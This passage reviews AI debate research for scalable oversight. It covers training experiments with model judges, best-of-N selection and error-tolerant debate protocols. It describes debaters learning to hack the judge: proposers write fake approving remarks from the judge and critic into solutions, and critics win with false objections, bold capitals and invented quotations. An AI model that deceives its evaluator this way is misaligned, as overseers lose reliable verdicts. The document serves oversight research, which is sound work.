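Debaters in the human studies could not try thousands of arguments on the same judge. Debaters can do this when the judge is a language model, because it answers quickly and without fatigue. If the model's weights also stay fixed, an argument that fools it once will probably fool it again. Training debaters against such a model is the closest available test of whether debaters can find a judge's weak points.

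### Why reward follows the judge's errors

Let *e* be the probability that the judge rules wrongly on an answer after hearing both sides. If each debater's reward is the share of verdicts it wins, their average rewards are as follows.

| Proposer's answer | Proposer's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 − *e* | *e* |
| Wrong | *e* | 1 − *e* |

A proposer defending a wrong answer can increase its reward only by making the judge err more often, and the same is true of a critic attacking a right answer.

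Suppose a proposer can either try to solve a hard problem, which works 60% of the time, or bluff with a confident wrong answer. The invented figures below show how the critic affects which strategy does better.

| | Right answers accepted | Honest mistakes accepted | Bluffs accepted | Reward for solving | Reward for bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 90% | 20% | 70% | 0.62 | 0.70 |
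| Critic exposes bluffs | 85% | 15% | 30% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Critic also wins with false objections | 40% | 10% | 10% | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Critic always wins | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Without a critic, training rewards the proposer more for bluffing than for solving the problem. A critic that exposes bluffs reverses this. Solving still brings more reward when the critic often defeats right answers with false objections, although the judge is then much less reliable. If the critic wins every debate, the proposer gets no reward either way, so training no longer favours right answers.

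A rising win rate doesn't show whether a proposer is solving more problems or fooling the judge more often. The sign of judge hacking is a win rate that rises while accuracy falls or the judge gets worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers can detect this only if they have the true answers and keep them out of the training reward.

Kenton and colleagues measure the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient. If the judge accepts *a* right answers and rejects *b*, and accepts *c* wrong answers and rejects *d*, the coefficient is

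(*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

The correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the truth is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose that early in training a proposer gets 70 of 100 answers right, and the judge accepts 60 of those and 8 of the 30 wrong ones. Later the proposer gets 72 right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 22 of the 28 wrong ones. The proposer's wins have risen from 68 to 92 with only two more right answers, and the coefficient has fallen from 0.58 to 0.31.

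### Training with and without a critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite whose weights stayed fixed, solved about 67% of the problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that but soon overtook it.

The same model played both proposer and critic, with different instructions for each role. Neither the judge nor the opponent saw its private reasoning. The judge voted eight times on each answer. For comparison, the researchers trained a proposer with no critic, and another rewarded using the true answers.

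| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems | Judge's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% | Fell steadily |
| Judge, with a critic | 4 | 74.7% | Held for much longer |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | No judge |

Adding a critic therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using the judge instead of the true answers. The gain is only two points, and the 45% depends on a single run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

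They consider it more important that accuracy with a critic levelled off after its peak instead of falling. Developers who lack true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't become less accurate if they train too long.

Some of this stability may have come from slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. These differences alone would delay judge hacking. But the transcripts suggest that the critic also mattered, because proposers trained with a critic did not develop the same tricks as those trained without one.

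The most common of those tricks was to write fake comments from the judge or the critic into the solution. Without a critic, about 90% of solutions contained fake comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Over the same training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one example, a boss adds nine numbered letters to the top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types from the top. At lunch, a colleague knows only that letter 8 has been typed. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and assumed that letter 9 would always come next. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive after she has typed some of the others. If *k* of the first seven letters remain,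 there are *k* + 2 possible orders rather than one, and the total is 704. The proposer's solution also included invented remarks in which the critic found no flaw and the judge called the logic clean. The real judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

An honest critic could have beaten this solution by pointing to the assumption about letter 9. Critics sometimes won this way. In another debate, the proposer found the minimum of an expression by assuming a certain sum could reach its lower bound. The critic, limited to 100 words, replied that no three positive numbers give that sum. The judge checked the claim and correctly rejected the solution.

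Making the steps smaller did not help without a critic. Kenton and colleagues had the proposer write its solution in short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time, but accuracy peaked lower than before and then fell faster. They suspect the format left the model less capacity for the mathematics. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions also failed and led to faster judge hacking.

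In a post about the experiment, the researchers suggest that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. An opposing debater can prevent this only if it doesn't exploit the judge too.

### The critic learns to exploit the judge

The long critiques that won almost every debate in the preliminary experiments also made the proposer's accuracy collapse. The result resembles the last row of the invented example, where a right answer gets no more reward than a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues now think that debate training will lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

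With limits of 50 to 150 words, the critic pointed out some real errors, but it also used bold type and capitals, and demanded that the judge reject the solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". At 150 words it became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

The critic also speaks last, so the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack. Suppose a critic can think of ten false objections to a right answer, and each has an independent 10% chance of convincing the judge. There is then a 65% chance that at least one would work. A critic that can predict the judge's reactions can pick one that works and raise only that.

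Kenton and colleagues say some of this advantage is deliberate. They keep only the proposer's first answer when they deploy the model and discard the critic's part, so a lying critic does no harm if it pushes the proposer towards better answers. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. This argument applies to debate as a training method. If people used the debate itself to judge whether an answer was right, a critic that won with false objections would mislead them directly.

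The word limit leaves too little room to explain subtle errors, but it does much less to restrain false objections, because a critic can assert a catastrophic flaw in ten words.

Explaining an error is harder still because the judge rules only on the final answer. Even after finding a faulty step, the judge may have to solve the problem itself to know whether the answer is wrong. In recursive debate, by contrast, it would only have to rule on the faulty step.

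Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters to argue about mathematics problems before a weaker judge. There too, the critic learned to exploit the judge with false objections, while the proposer became more accurate. Before training, the model could already solve most of the problems and was good at criticising solutions, so it had less to learn than the model in the DeepMind experiment.

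Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse because training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. In the third row of the invented example, the judge rejects 60% of right answers, but a right answer is still four times as likely to win as a wrong one.

Kenton and colleagues instructed both debaters to deceive a weakened judge. Throughout training, the critic claimed to find arithmetic errors that didn't exist, and the judge believed it. The proposer nevertheless learned to ignore its instruction to give wrong answers, and its peak accuracy roughly matched that of ordinary debate. But the judge was less reliable than in ordinary debate, which the proposer's accuracy alone would not have revealed.

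Even when training reaches a stable result, the debaters may not have found the judge's worst errors. Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training to see whether either was still improving. The critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training and the proposer after about 40%. A different training method might have found more effective attacks, honest or dishonest.

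### Giving the proposer a reply

To see how debate works when the judge can't solve the problem itself, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the question, and these bluffs easily swayed the judge. The critic's valid objections were mostly to copying mistakes.

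Letting the proposer answer the critique made the weakened judge more reliable. It became nearly as accurate as the standard judge had been with a critique and no reply. In preliminary tests, adding a reply did not help the standard judge, probably because it stayed reliable without one.

In one of these debates, the critic asked the judge to concentrate on a derivative in a correct solution and on the conclusions drawn from it, without alleging an error or giving any reason to doubt them. This is a simple form of steering. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and explained what it showed, and the judge accepted the solution.

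The replies fell short of ideal honest argument, since proposers learned to use capitals and to accuse the critic of misrepresenting them. Kenton and colleagues regard the better verdicts as tentative evidence in favour of longer debates, but say neither side's later turns were what they had hoped for.

### Choosing the best of many arguments

Training is expensive, and its results depend on many technical settings. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested a cheaper substitute called best-of-*N*. A model writes *N* answers to a question, and the one the judge scores highest becomes its answer. Increasing *N* selects more strongly for answers the judge prefers, without changing the model.

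The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, as the main judge. For each of 28 questions, they generated 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 replies to each critique. With so many alternatives, they could vary the pressure on each side separately. If an answer ranks *r*th from the bottom in a pool of *K*, the probability that the best of *n* random draws selects it is

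(*r*/*K*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*K*)ⁿ

The judge's favourite among 50 answers has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw and an 18% chance with ten. To optimise both sides, the researchers first give more weight to the critiques that hurt each answer most, then to the answers that hold up best against them.

On programming problems, choosing answers by the judge's score alone raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding one ordinary critique reversed the fall in accuracy. A critique also reduced overfitting to the judge on formal proofs, which a computer can check. But on visual puzzles, the judge's score was already a good guide, and using it raised accuracy by about 20 points.

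A further reply from the proposer improved accuracy on programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on proofs. To check whether the benefit came only from producing more text, the researchers gave the proposer a similar amount of extra thinking instead. Debate still did better on programming problems and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on proofs.

Choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference to accuracy. In a follow-up analysis published with the study, most of the benefit of extra critiques and replies came from averaging the judge's scores over them, rather than from selecting the most effective ones. Averaging, like voting, can reduce random errors but not systematic ones.

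The overall result combines different effects on individual questions. Stronger critiques helped on five of the ten programming problems, where the critic could find an input on which a wrong program failed. On one problem the critic could not find such an input, and selecting stronger critiques reduced accuracy.

One of the successful critiques shows how a judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. The program had to calculate how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point in a network. In the smallest case that exposes the error, a walker starts at the middle of three points in a row. The first move reaches one end, and reaching the other end takes four more on average, so the answer is five. The program gave six. The critique correctly said that six was wrong, but claimed that the answer was four. The judge put the program's chance of being correct at 0%, compared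 with 59% after a weaker critique that found no counterexample. A judge that accepts the critique's mistaken calculation might also accept a false counterexample to a correct program.

Arcadia Alignment's result on optimising the critic seems to conflict with that of Kenton and colleagues. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that critics that did not learn alongside the proposer were no better than having no critic, and concluded that training both was essential. The two results could both be right if the proposer needs a long time to learn to beat a fixed critic. Choosing the best of 10 or 20 answers may put too little pressure on the proposer for it to learn this. Arcadia Alignment raises this possibility, and its estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit from optimising the critic.

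Best-of-*N* also treats each question separately, so a debater cannot learn a trick on one question and use it on the next. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, accuracy on new problems suffered more than the ability to win the judge's votes. They suggest that the judge makes the same errors across many problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each one. A dishonest debater might therefore need only a few exploitable steps in training to learn a trick that works on many other steps.

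### Debate before any optimisation

Elasky and colleagues neither trained the debaters nor selected their arguments in the comparison described earlier, which tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. The critic helped only in the three pairs where it classified answers better than the judge and the judge kept checking its claims. The researchers reviewed transcripts that ended in a correct verdict to see how often the judge had checked for itself.

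| Stronger debater and weaker judge | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic | Gain from full debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 94–99% | 97–98% | 7.3–14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 78–88% | 91–100% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 98–100% | 100% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% | 1.4 (not significant) |
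| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% | −0.2 (not significant) |

The ranges for checking cover debates or consultancies with and without a second round of arguments. The first pair's gain depended on the wording of the judge's instructions.

In the first three pairs, adding a critic made the judge accept fewer wrong answers, lowering the share by 7 to 10 points, without making it reject noticeably more right ones. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, since removing the later arguments left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. The critics here had not learned to bluff, so there was less for a reply to correct, and the result is consistent with replies being useful in training.

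In these three pairs, the judge's score after a debate was also within three points of the critic's own. That is good when the critic is honest, but these critics could agree with the proposer, and nobody rewarded them for winning. In the DeepMind experiment, the critic had almost stopped agreeing by the end of training. Once a critic disputes every answer, its disagreement gives the judge no information about whether the answer is right, even if the model could classify answers well when asked. The judge can still learn from the criticism by checking the particular objection, but not by taking the critic's word that the answer is wrong.

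Test results for the untrained debaters might therefore not hold for the trained ones. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking before deployment whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. Anyone who trains the critic would have to repeat both checks throughout training.

### From model judges to human judges

Debaters have an incentive to exploit a judge's errors, whoever the judge is. If a human's verdicts set the reward, debaters will get more reward by finding arguments that mislead that person, and the critic will still benefit from replying last.

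The particular tricks are less likely to carry over to human judges. Few people would accept a solution because it includes a fake statement that the judge is convinced. Capitals and talk of catastrophic flaws might work at first, but a human would probably start to discount them after seeing the same language in every debate. The judge in these experiments could not learn from one debate to the next. But the experiments on political persuasion found that long messages full of claims also persuade people, so a critic might exploit length with either kind of judge.

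Kenton and colleagues warn that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, and that the gap between a human and a much more capable AI may produce different failures. Their judge also had an unusual advantage in mathematics, because it could often solve the problem itself. A human supervising work beyond his ability can't check the whole answer this way, so he is more like the weakened judge, which believed the critic's bluffs. Recursive debate might restore the check, but none of these experiments tested that format or let debaters choose which sub-claim the judge would decide.

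Human judges also couldn't supply enough verdicts for this kind of training. Even 10,000 debates with eight votes each would require 80,000 verdicts, about 12 times as many as Khan and colleagues collected in total. Kenton and colleagues expect current AI systems to judge the next generation, with people designing the rules and auditing the results. If developers instead train a model to imitate human judges, debaters could exploit the human errors it reproduces and the cases where it judges differently from people.

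## Debate rules that tolerate some judge errors

Most proofs about debate assume that the human judge answers the final question correctly. A few newer protocols tolerate some errors, either by the judge or in the argument itself.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

A guarantee that holds "in the worst case" may hold for every question under debate, rather than only on average. It may hold against every strategy an opponent could use, rather than only some. Or it may hold wherever the judge's errors fall, rather than only when they are random or absent. A proof can establish one of these guarantees without establishing the others. The third matters most when a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards the steps that the judge gets wrong.

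Geoffrey Irving's 2025 post, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a protocol in which the critic can overwrite a limited share of the judge's answers. Prover-estimator debate, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, protects a true claim only if small errors in its sub-claims can't overturn it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, turns that condition into a rule the critic can enforce. *How to Avoid Debate*, by Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), removes the opponent and has the human check a single AI's work at random.

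| Protocol | Which questions? | Which strategies? | Which judge errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting answers | Every question | Best play by debaters with unlimited computing power | Any, up to a fixed share of questions |
| Prover-estimator debate | Average over a distribution | For false claims, an estimator that has adapted to the prover | None |
| Sensitivity challenge | Every question | Any strategy | None |
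| Checking a single AI | Every question | Any strategy, though the cheapest version assumes limited computing power | None |

Only the first protocol allows for systematic errors by the judge. The other three limit the damage from an AI's false answers, and their proofs assume the human's answers are correct.

Random errors are easier to handle. Holland and colleagues describe a debate with a stochastic oracle, which represents the human judge and may answer the same question differently each time. The proof requires the computation to be *K*-Lipschitz, meaning that a slight shift in the oracle's probability of answering yes shifts the probability of the final result by at most *K* times as much. Asking the human the same question repeatedly then gives an accurate enough estimate of how often they say yes to settle the dispute.

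### Letting the critic overwrite some answers

An honest critic who brings the debate to the courier's average speed normally has to persuade the judge that 45 km/h is wrong. Under Irving's rules it could overrule him. The designers assume that the judge is wrong on at most a share ε of questions, without knowing which ones. The debate then runs as follows:

1. The critic chooses a set of questions that makes up at most a share ε of the total.
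2. The two sides debate as usual.
3. If the debate reaches a question in the set, the critic's answer replaces the judge's.

When the claim is false, the critic can put the questions the judge gets wrong into its set and supply the right answers. The debate then goes as it would with a perfect judge, and the false claim loses. The proposer therefore gains nothing by steering the debate towards the judge's errors, as long as there are few enough of them and the critic knows where they are.

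These rules make true claims harder to defend, because a dishonest critic can replace right answers with wrong ones. Irving concludes that when both sides have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win if and only if some argument holds up despite wrong answers to a fraction ε of the questions. Since the judge's mistakes can add to the critic's changes, a true argument should, to be safe, hold up despite wrong answers to a fraction 2ε.

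Suppose an argument involves 100 equally weighted questions and ε is 3%, so the critic can overwrite three answers. If the argument is a chain like the warehouse's running totals, one overwritten answer defeats it. But if the claim is that most of 100 independent findings support a conclusion, and 60 of them do, the critic can only reduce the count to 57. If the judge wrongly rejects three more, the remaining 54 are still a majority.

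### The share depends on what is counted

In that example, ε was a share of the argument's own questions. Irving calls his protocol misleading as stated because he has not specified the distribution that ε is measured over. If ε is instead a share of the natural distribution, the same 100 questions might make up only a billionth of it, and the critic could overwrite all of them and use almost none of its allowance.

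Wei Dai raised this problem in the comments on the post, using the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will eventually stop. No general procedure can answer this for every program. Dai imagines replacing the human with an oracle that always knows the answer, and measuring ε uniformly over all programs. A debate about one program involves only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, so the critic can overwrite every useful answer. The proposer then has a very hard task unless it can settle the question without the oracle.

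Dai notes that this assumes the critic chooses its set after seeing the question under debate, and asks whether that is right. In Irving's more detailed version, the question comes first. Irving's published reply covers only how to set ε, so the objection remains unanswered. Dai was unsure, though, how relevant the analogy is to human judgment.

The designers could instead measure the share over the induced distribution, which would stop the critic from overwriting everything relevant. But the judge may be wrong on a much larger share of those questions. The invented judge who errs on 2.5% of natural steps would err on 14% if debaters steered a fifth of debates to his weak steps. Then ε would have to be at least 14%, and a true argument might have to hold up despite wrong answers to 28% of its questions. The induced distribution also depends on the rules, so the designers would have to measure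 it again after training debaters under the new rules.

### A frozen copy of the critic

The critic cannot write down its set, because the set has to cover every question the debate might reach. Irving instead uses a frozen copy of the critic, an idea borrowed from cross-examination. The system saves this copy once the debaters have seen the question, and can then ask it whether to overwrite the answer to any particular question. The system resets the copy each time so that it cannot base its choices on earlier ones.

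The system also tries the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. Suppose ε is 2% and the system allows up to five rejections in a sample of 100. A copy that rejects 2% of questions passes 98% of the time, while one that rejects 10% passes 6% of the time. But if debates lead to strange questions that rarely appear in the sample, the copy can reject all of them and still pass.

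Both debaters know what the copy will reject. This should help an honest proposer with several good arguments, because it can choose one that avoids the overwritten questions.

The copy has to work out its choices before the argument develops, which is a harder problem. Irving considers building up the set of choices gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but doesn't know how. The same questions may come up in different branches, so the system can't simply give each branch its own part of the allowance. He is also unsure what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, since they could then use only sets they can describe efficiently. A critic that can't predict the judge's errors may be allowed to correct them but not know which answers to change.

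### Choosing the size of the allowance

Dai also asks how an experiment could establish ε when nobody knows the right answers to many of the questions that matter. Irving suggests comparing ordinary judgments with those of larger, more expert teams with more time. This would give some idea of the error rate, but only if researchers knew the distribution of questions, which he considers hard. The comparison would also miss any mistakes the experts share with the ordinary judges.

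Irving's other suggestion is to raise ε until the system starts to fail at useful work, such as AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. He concedes that this "isn't amazing". It would show how much interference the system can tolerate before true arguments fail, but the judge's error rate could still be higher. If the system started to fail at an allowance of 4% and the judge was wrong on 10% of relevant questions, a dishonest proposer could exploit most of the judge's errors.

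Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argues that a single error rate is too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and manipulation can push those mistakes in a particular direction. ε would therefore have to cover the judge's errors after the most misleading presentation the debaters can produce. Measuring his errors on plainly worded questions could set ε too low.

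### Arguments that survive small errors

In prover-estimator debate, the prover picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. In the last round, the judge answers the remaining question. The prover gains the distance between the estimate and the judge's answer if it named the right direction, and loses that amount if it didn't. In earlier rounds, the rules compare the estimator's probability for a claim with the one implied by its probabilities for the sub-claims.

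This rule protects an honest estimator from obfuscated arguments. Suppose the prover offers ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and calls the estimate too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so its average gain is zero. It does no better by calling the estimate too high.

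Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can keep the prover's average gains small with computing effort comparable to the prover's. But the effort rises steeply with the number of sub-claims, *q*. Their bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which grows eightfold with each extra sub-claim.

A dishonest estimator can use the same probabilities against a true claim. Suppose the main claim holds only if all ten sub-claims are true, and they all are. The estimator gives the main claim a 0% chance, saying that exactly one sub-claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each sub-claim again gets 90%, which is consistent with 0% for the main claim. The estimator is wrong by 100 percentage points about the main claim, but the prover can show an error of only ten points on any sub-claim it pursues.

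Stability limits how far an error can shrink in this way. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if the main answer has at most a probability ρδ of being wrong whenever each sub-answer has at most a probability δ of being wrong, however the errors coincide. If a claim is true only when all ten of its sub-claims are true, ρ is 10. The rules multiply the stakes by ρ at each level, so an estimator that makes its error smaller is penalized proportionally more for the error that remains.

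The original 2025 definition of stability used conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one sub-claim is true given the answers to others. This led to an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found the error, and the July 2026 revision uses each sub-claim's overall probability instead.

The prover needs a stable argument only to defend a true claim, and some true claims lose because nobody can find one. An honest estimator can win on average against a false claim, whether or not the argument for it is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept the loss of some true claims because, under these rules, an unstable argument for a true claim can look the same as one for a false claim.

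The guarantee against false claims holds on average across questions. It also relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player (here the prover) commits to a strategy and the other (the estimator) then finds its best reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend training the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces an estimator that has adapted to its current strategy.

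They leave systematic human error to future work, but the size of the rewards suggests why it could be serious. With ρ = 4 and five levels, an honest prover facing an honest estimator earns 1/4⁶, or about 0.00024, while the last round can pay up to 1. Suppose that once in every thousand debates, a dishonest prover can reach a true statement that the judge rejects. If the estimator confidently gives the correct probability, the prover gains an average of about 0.001 per debate, about four times the reward for honesty. The estimator could prevent this by predicting the judge's mistake, but then it would no longer be giving the true answer. This is an inference from the payoffs, since the theorem takes the judge's answer as the truth.

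### Challenging an argument as too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, covers the same class of problems with a simpler protocol and a stronger guarantee. The proposer splits a claim into sub-claims and states an answer to each. If the critic shows that the main answer depends too heavily on a few of them, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise, the critic draws one sub-claim at random, with probabilities set by the protocol, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. When the debate reaches a claim that isn't split further, the judge answers it, and the proposer wins if its answer matches the judge's.

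The critic measures the dependence by a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. Call a group of sub-answers decisive if reversing all of them would reverse the main answer. Now give each sub-claim a weight *t* of zero or more, so that every decisive group has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that makes this possible:

ρ = min Σ *t_i*, with Σ *t_i* ≥ 1 over every decisive group

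If a claim holds only when all 99 of its sub-claims hold, reversing the answer to any one of them is enough to overturn it. Each sub-claim therefore needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 99. A claim that needs only a majority of its sub-claims is less sensitive, because overturning a clear majority takes many reversals.

These weights also tell the critic how to draw. If the main answer is false, the false sub-answers must together form a decisive group, because correcting them would reverse it. Their combined weight is at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ. A critic that draws in proportion to weight therefore lands on a false sub-answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ, without knowing which ones are false. If this has to happen at each of *d* levels, the chance of catching the proposer is at least

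1/ρ^*d*

With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64. The two sides may need to run the debate 293 times to have a 99% chance of catching a false claim at least once. That is still much less work than checking everything, since three levels contain 970,299 final questions if each claim splits into 99.

The proposer's best strategy is to state and answer truthfully, whatever the critic does. An honest critic can also achieve its guarantee without knowing the proposer's strategy. The protection applies to each question separately, so false claims about rare subjects are treated no more leniently than those about common ones.

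Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking questions. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right with probability 1 − η needs at least (1 − 2η)ρ^*d* questions. In the example above, it needs at least 52 to be right 90% of the time. This bound holds even if an honest critic helps and the checker can see the whole tree. A checker that asks too few questions will rarely look at some decisive group of final answers, so if that group is reversed, the correct verdict changes but the checker usually sees the same answers.

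Classical results in computer science avoid this limit by using the internal workings of the computation they check. Li and colleagues point out that doing the same with a person would require being able to "read the code" of human judgment, which they consider implausible.

### Ninety-nine papers

Suppose a proposer claims that most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption. A majority is 50, so if the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it.

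If the proposer says that exactly 50 do, it may need to lie about only one paper. A critic that draws one of those 50 at random may have only a 2% chance of finding the lie. If the judge would wrongly accept that paper, even checking all 50 would not help. The claim has a sensitivity of 50, so under a limit of 4 the critic can reject the argument without examining any paper.

If the proposer instead says that 66 papers support the assumption, at least 17 of those answers must be lies. One random draw finds a lie with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. The sensitivity is 66/17, about 3.9, just below the limit of 4, and 66 is the smallest count that passes. A proposer with 60 genuine supporting papers would lose, although its claim is true. Raising the limit to 6 would admit its argument, but a three-level debate would then need roughly 3.4 times as many runs (6³ = 216 compared with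 4³ = 64).

If the judge would wrongly accept ten of the 17 lies, the chance of catching one in a single draw falls from 17/66 to 7/66, or 11%. The critic then needs 27 draws instead of 11 for a 95% chance of catching at least one. With that many draws, the dishonest proposer is still likely to lose. To be safe, it would need the judge to miss all 17 lies, compared with only one under the claim of exactly 50.

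Stability therefore helps if the judge is unreliable on only a few isolated steps. It helps less with systematic errors, because one misunderstanding can affect many papers. Suppose 17 papers all use the same invalid statistical method and the judge doesn't recognise the flaw. The proposer has to get 17 lies past the judge, but they all depend on that one misunderstanding.

### A dishonest critic may need only one mistake

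The same protocol is easier for a dishonest critic to exploit. Suppose 66 of the papers support the assumption, the proposer says so, and the judge would wrongly reject one of them. A critic that ignores the prescribed probabilities can pick that paper. The judge's answer then differs from the proposer's, and the proposer loses the debate, even though 65 supporting papers would still be a large majority.

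This does not contradict the proof, which defines the correct answer to each final question as the oracle's answer. If the judge is never wrong, an honest proposer always agrees with him, so it makes no difference which sub-claim the critic picks. The weakness appears only when a fallible human replaces the oracle, a case the paper does not analyse. This weakness is an inference from the rule for the final question, and it depends on the critic being free to choose the sub-claim.

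The designers could remove that freedom by having a computer calculate the weights and make the draw, since the weights depend only on how the claim splits and on the proposer's answers. The draw would then land on the misjudged paper only once in 66 times on average. But repeating the draw to catch dishonest proposers also gives the judge more chances to reject an honest one. Over 11 draws, an honest proposer would lose at least once 15% of the time with one misjudged paper, and 84% of the time with ten.

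Counting how often the proposer loses, instead of stopping at the first loss, helps if the judge makes few enough errors. If he wrongly rejects *m* papers, a true claim fails on *m* out of 66. If he misses *m* of the 17 lies behind a false claim, the false claim fails on only 17 − *m*. The judge can separate the two only if *m* is smaller than 17 − *m*, so he can make at most eight errors. With ten, the true claim fails on ten papers and the false one on seven, so the true claim looks worse.

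Having several levels makes this harder. In the three-level example, a false claim may lose only one run in 64, about 1.6%, even with a perfect judge. The invented judge's average error of 2.5% is higher than that. If he wrongly rejected 2.5% of the true final statements, an honest proposer would almost certainly lose at least one of the 293 runs. The designers could look for a small difference in the loss rates, but they would need a precise estimate of how often the judge errs on the statements that reach him.

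A judge may also make a mistake before the debate reaches a final question. The protocol requires everyone to agree on a rule for combining sub-answers, and it assumes that a human can easily verify whether a split is valid. If the judge wrongly accepts that true sub-claims imply the courier's speed of 45 km/h, neither careful sampling nor correct answers to the final questions would reveal the error.

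### Checking a single AI without an opponent

Chen and colleagues were partly motivated by the concern that debate relies on at least one of the two systems being truthful. Their setting avoids the risk of a dishonest critic by using a single AI, which claims the result of a computation that makes many queries to a human or a database. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) credits them with starting the study of such proofs for scalable oversight without a truthful prover.

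Their main condition is that the computation must be ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same if at most a share ε of the answers are wrong. A wrong answer early on can change which questions come later, so the definition follows its effects through the rest of the computation. The cheapest protocol for such computations has four steps:

1. The AI carries out the whole computation and records every question and answer.
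2. It sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which prevents it from changing an entry later without detection.
3. It proves cryptographically that the computation gives the claimed result if the recorded answers are right.
4. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random, has the AI reveal them, and puts those questions to the human.

If ε is 5%, the human answers 40 questions, whether the record contains a thousand answers or a million. When more than 5% of the recorded answers are false, the chance that all 40 checks miss them is below 13%. Three rounds reduce that chance to about 0.2%. If 5% or fewer are false, the AI may escape detection, but the result is still correct.

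The protocol that requires the least communication and checking assumes that the AI lacks the computing power to break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give versions that work against an AI with unlimited computing power, but these require more communication and checking. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the number of questions for the human also grows with the number of such stages.

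Random checks remove much of the opportunity to steer the debate toward steps the human judges unreliably. The computation is fixed at the start, so the AI cannot invent a convenient way to split the claim, and no debater chooses which entry the human sees. But nobody explains a difficult entry to the human or points out its flaw.

The protocol does not explicitly allow for errors by the human, but the computation's robustness leaves some room for them. Suppose the computation can survive 5% wrong answers and the human is consistently wrong on 2%. A dishonest AI could record those wrong answers without risk, so the checks would have to limit its other false answers to 3%, which takes about 67 questions. If an honest AI recorded the truth throughout, the human would wrongly reject at least one of the 67 entries about 74% of the time. It would do better to record the answers the human would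 give, and the result would still be correct because the computation can tolerate 2% wrong answers.

This inference lets us test the approach by asking whether the computation would reach the right result if the human answered every question himself, mistakes included. If it would, the checks only have to show that the AI has followed his answers closely enough. Chen and colleagues suggest making more tasks robust by rewording questions or taking a majority vote among several people. Rewording might correct a mistake caused by the original wording, but neither method would correct a mistaken belief that everyone shares.

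They also study a second setting in which the computation need not be robust and the checker needs only one question. The oracle must follow a low-degree polynomial, a type of formula so constrained that a false version differs from it almost everywhere. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* similarly notes that classical interactive proofs work with an oracle if the checker can also consult its polynomial extension. A database can be converted into such a polynomial, but nobody has one for human judgment.

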